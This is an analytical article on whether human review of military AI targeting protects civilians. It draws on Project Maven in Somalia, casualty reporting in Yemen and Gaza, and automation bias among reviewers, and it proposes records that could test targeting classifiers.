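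*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people sorting images of blood cells, describes the prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to overlook what they are searching for when it is rare. A second reviewer may add little, because reviewers who see the same mix of cases can make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each catch half the errors would together catch 75% if their misses were unrelated, but only 50% if they missed the same errors.

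Training reviewers to consider a system's reliability helps only if they receive accurate information about it. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that an adviser had been extensively tested. But Air Force Times, citing a general's remarks to Defense One, reports that one US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time while rating its confidence at 90%. A reviewer trained to consider reliability could reasonably have relied on that rating and trusted a system that was usually wrong.

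### When does review help?

Review is most likely to work when the reviewer has information the model lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI advice in courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Another study found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. When researchers included additional information, these judges' decisions became easier to predict, which suggests that they were using it well, while the weaker judges' decisions became harder to predict.

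People do not always improve on software when they overrule it. In one laboratory experiment that the survey describes, people who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Kahn and colleagues give a military example from 1988, when the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification.

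A reviewer of the public works driver's file would need the same safeguards as the lawyers who label test files, such as seeing the evidence before the score, and enough time to use them. Training individual officers can't make up for bad procedures, and Kahn and colleagues warn that officers could still make mistakes if their orders told them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified. An officer who used Maven described rapidly agreeing with its conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes him from Katrina Manson's book on the project.

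An army could measure its reviewers' detection rate by mixing files of confirmed civilians into a practice queue that cannot lead to an attack. If reviewers rejected 60 of 100 such files, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The files would have to include hard cases, as in the tests of the model itself.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Experiments cannot show whether AI changes how many civilians die in a real campaign. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. The figures below are Airwars' counts, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except deaths per strike, which is calculated from them.

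| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine of 64 to 31 of 153, but that change could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about 17.

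Other changes at about the same time could each have increased civilian deaths without AI. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely.

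It is also unclear how much US forces used Maven in the second period. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it could sometimes help them spot people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Maven detected objects in drone footage rather than scoring people's phone records, so its errors differed from those of a model that mistakes a journalist for a courier.

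The comparison therefore cannot show that AI caused the additional deaths. It does weaken the claim that AI protects civilians, because the death toll rose after the software arrived and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. But he could not rule out that Maven had reduced harm and that looser rules had cancelled out the benefit. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

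A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. According to Airwars, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and a Central Command official said Maven had helped identify them. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identified a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the first civilian killed in strikes that officials acknowledged were AI-assisted. When later asked about AI's role, Central Command said it "did not know".

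### Why are the dead poor test data?

An attacker's casualty records may not be an independent check on its targeting, because the people who chose the targets may also have classified the dead as fighters or civilians. After a strike near the Somali town of El Buur in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, The Intercept (2019) reported. A Pentagon investigation, which The Intercept (2023) published, found that the forces had followed standard procedures.

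A developer who had used the first announcement as test data would have counted the strike as five correct identifications. Larger totals have the same weakness. The War Horse reported that US strikes in Somalia had killed an estimated 1,807 to 2,422 al-Shabab fighters, while Africa Command acknowledged four civilian deaths. Taken at face value, these figures mean that civilians made up about 0.2% of the dead. Yet in the first half of 2019 alone, the command's internal documents listed allegations that US and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, according to The Intercept (2020).

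Even an accurate count of civilian deaths would not give a classifier's false discovery rate, because the count includes bystanders. A strike that kills a correctly identified commander and nine neighbours adds nine civilian deaths but no classification error, while a strike that kills one misidentified man at home alone adds one civilian death and one error.

The same problem affects the most detailed figures for Gaza. In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported that a classified Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17% of the total. The army did not dispute the data when +972 Magazine first asked. It later told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but did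 not say which figures were wrong.

Many of the dead were bystanders, so the 17% does not mean that Israel's targeting systems misidentified 83% of their targets. The figure is also an inexact measure of how many fighters died. The database leaves out fighters whom the army could not name, and 5,000 such deaths would raise the share to 26%. It could also include civilians, such as civil defence workers, whom the army had wrongly listed as fighters.

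### The US report for 2025

The Pentagon must report to Congress each year on civilian casualties from its operations. Zahn's *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) gives the official totals for 2025 as 153 civilians killed and 243 injured. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted killing 80 civilians in an attack on a port in Yemen and 68 in an attack on a detention centre there. A third strike in Yemen killed five, bringing the total for the three attacks to 153.

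Airwars found that the Yemen campaign killed at least 224 civilians in at least 30 incidents. Its counts largely agree with the official ones for the strikes where it gives both. It counted at least 84 deaths at the port, slightly more than the official figure, and three or four in the smallest of the three incidents, slightly fewer than the official figure. Airwars and the official record differ mainly on which incidents harmed civilians at all.

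Critics also object that the Pentagon's annual report acknowledges no civilian harm from the 2025 strikes in Nigeria and Syria and omits the attacks on alleged drug boats. Officials call the people on those boats "narco-terrorists", so their deaths do not add to the civilian total. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) disputes the Pentagon's claim of "a strong record of compliance with the law of war". Airwars nevertheless calls the annual report a positive example because few militaries publish anything similar.

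### What would a usable record contain?

A casualty total cannot test a classifier. An army would need a record for each person its software proposed, including those whom reviewers rejected.

| Entry | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Model version, score and threshold | Checking whether errors rise when the threshold falls |
| Operating definition in force that day | Separating definition errors from model errors |
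| What the reviewer saw, decided and how long it took | Finding out when review catches mistakes |
| Whether each dead person was the intended target or a bystander | Separating misidentification from other civilian harm |
| Evidence of the person's role that the model did not use | Judging legal status independently |
| "Unknown" as a separate status | Preventing officials from counting unidentified men as fighters |

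Investigators independent of the targeting team would have to complete the last three entries and correct them when new evidence appears. They should also examine a random sample of strikes that nobody has complained about, because families may have no safe way to contact the army that attacked them.

The United States now has fewer people to do this work. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the military's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and Central Command's casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that he abolished "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm during operations, and removed senior military lawyers.

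Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), the command announced at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia from January through November 2026. Without official casualty figures for those strikes, researchers can't repeat Shabibi's comparison with outside counts.
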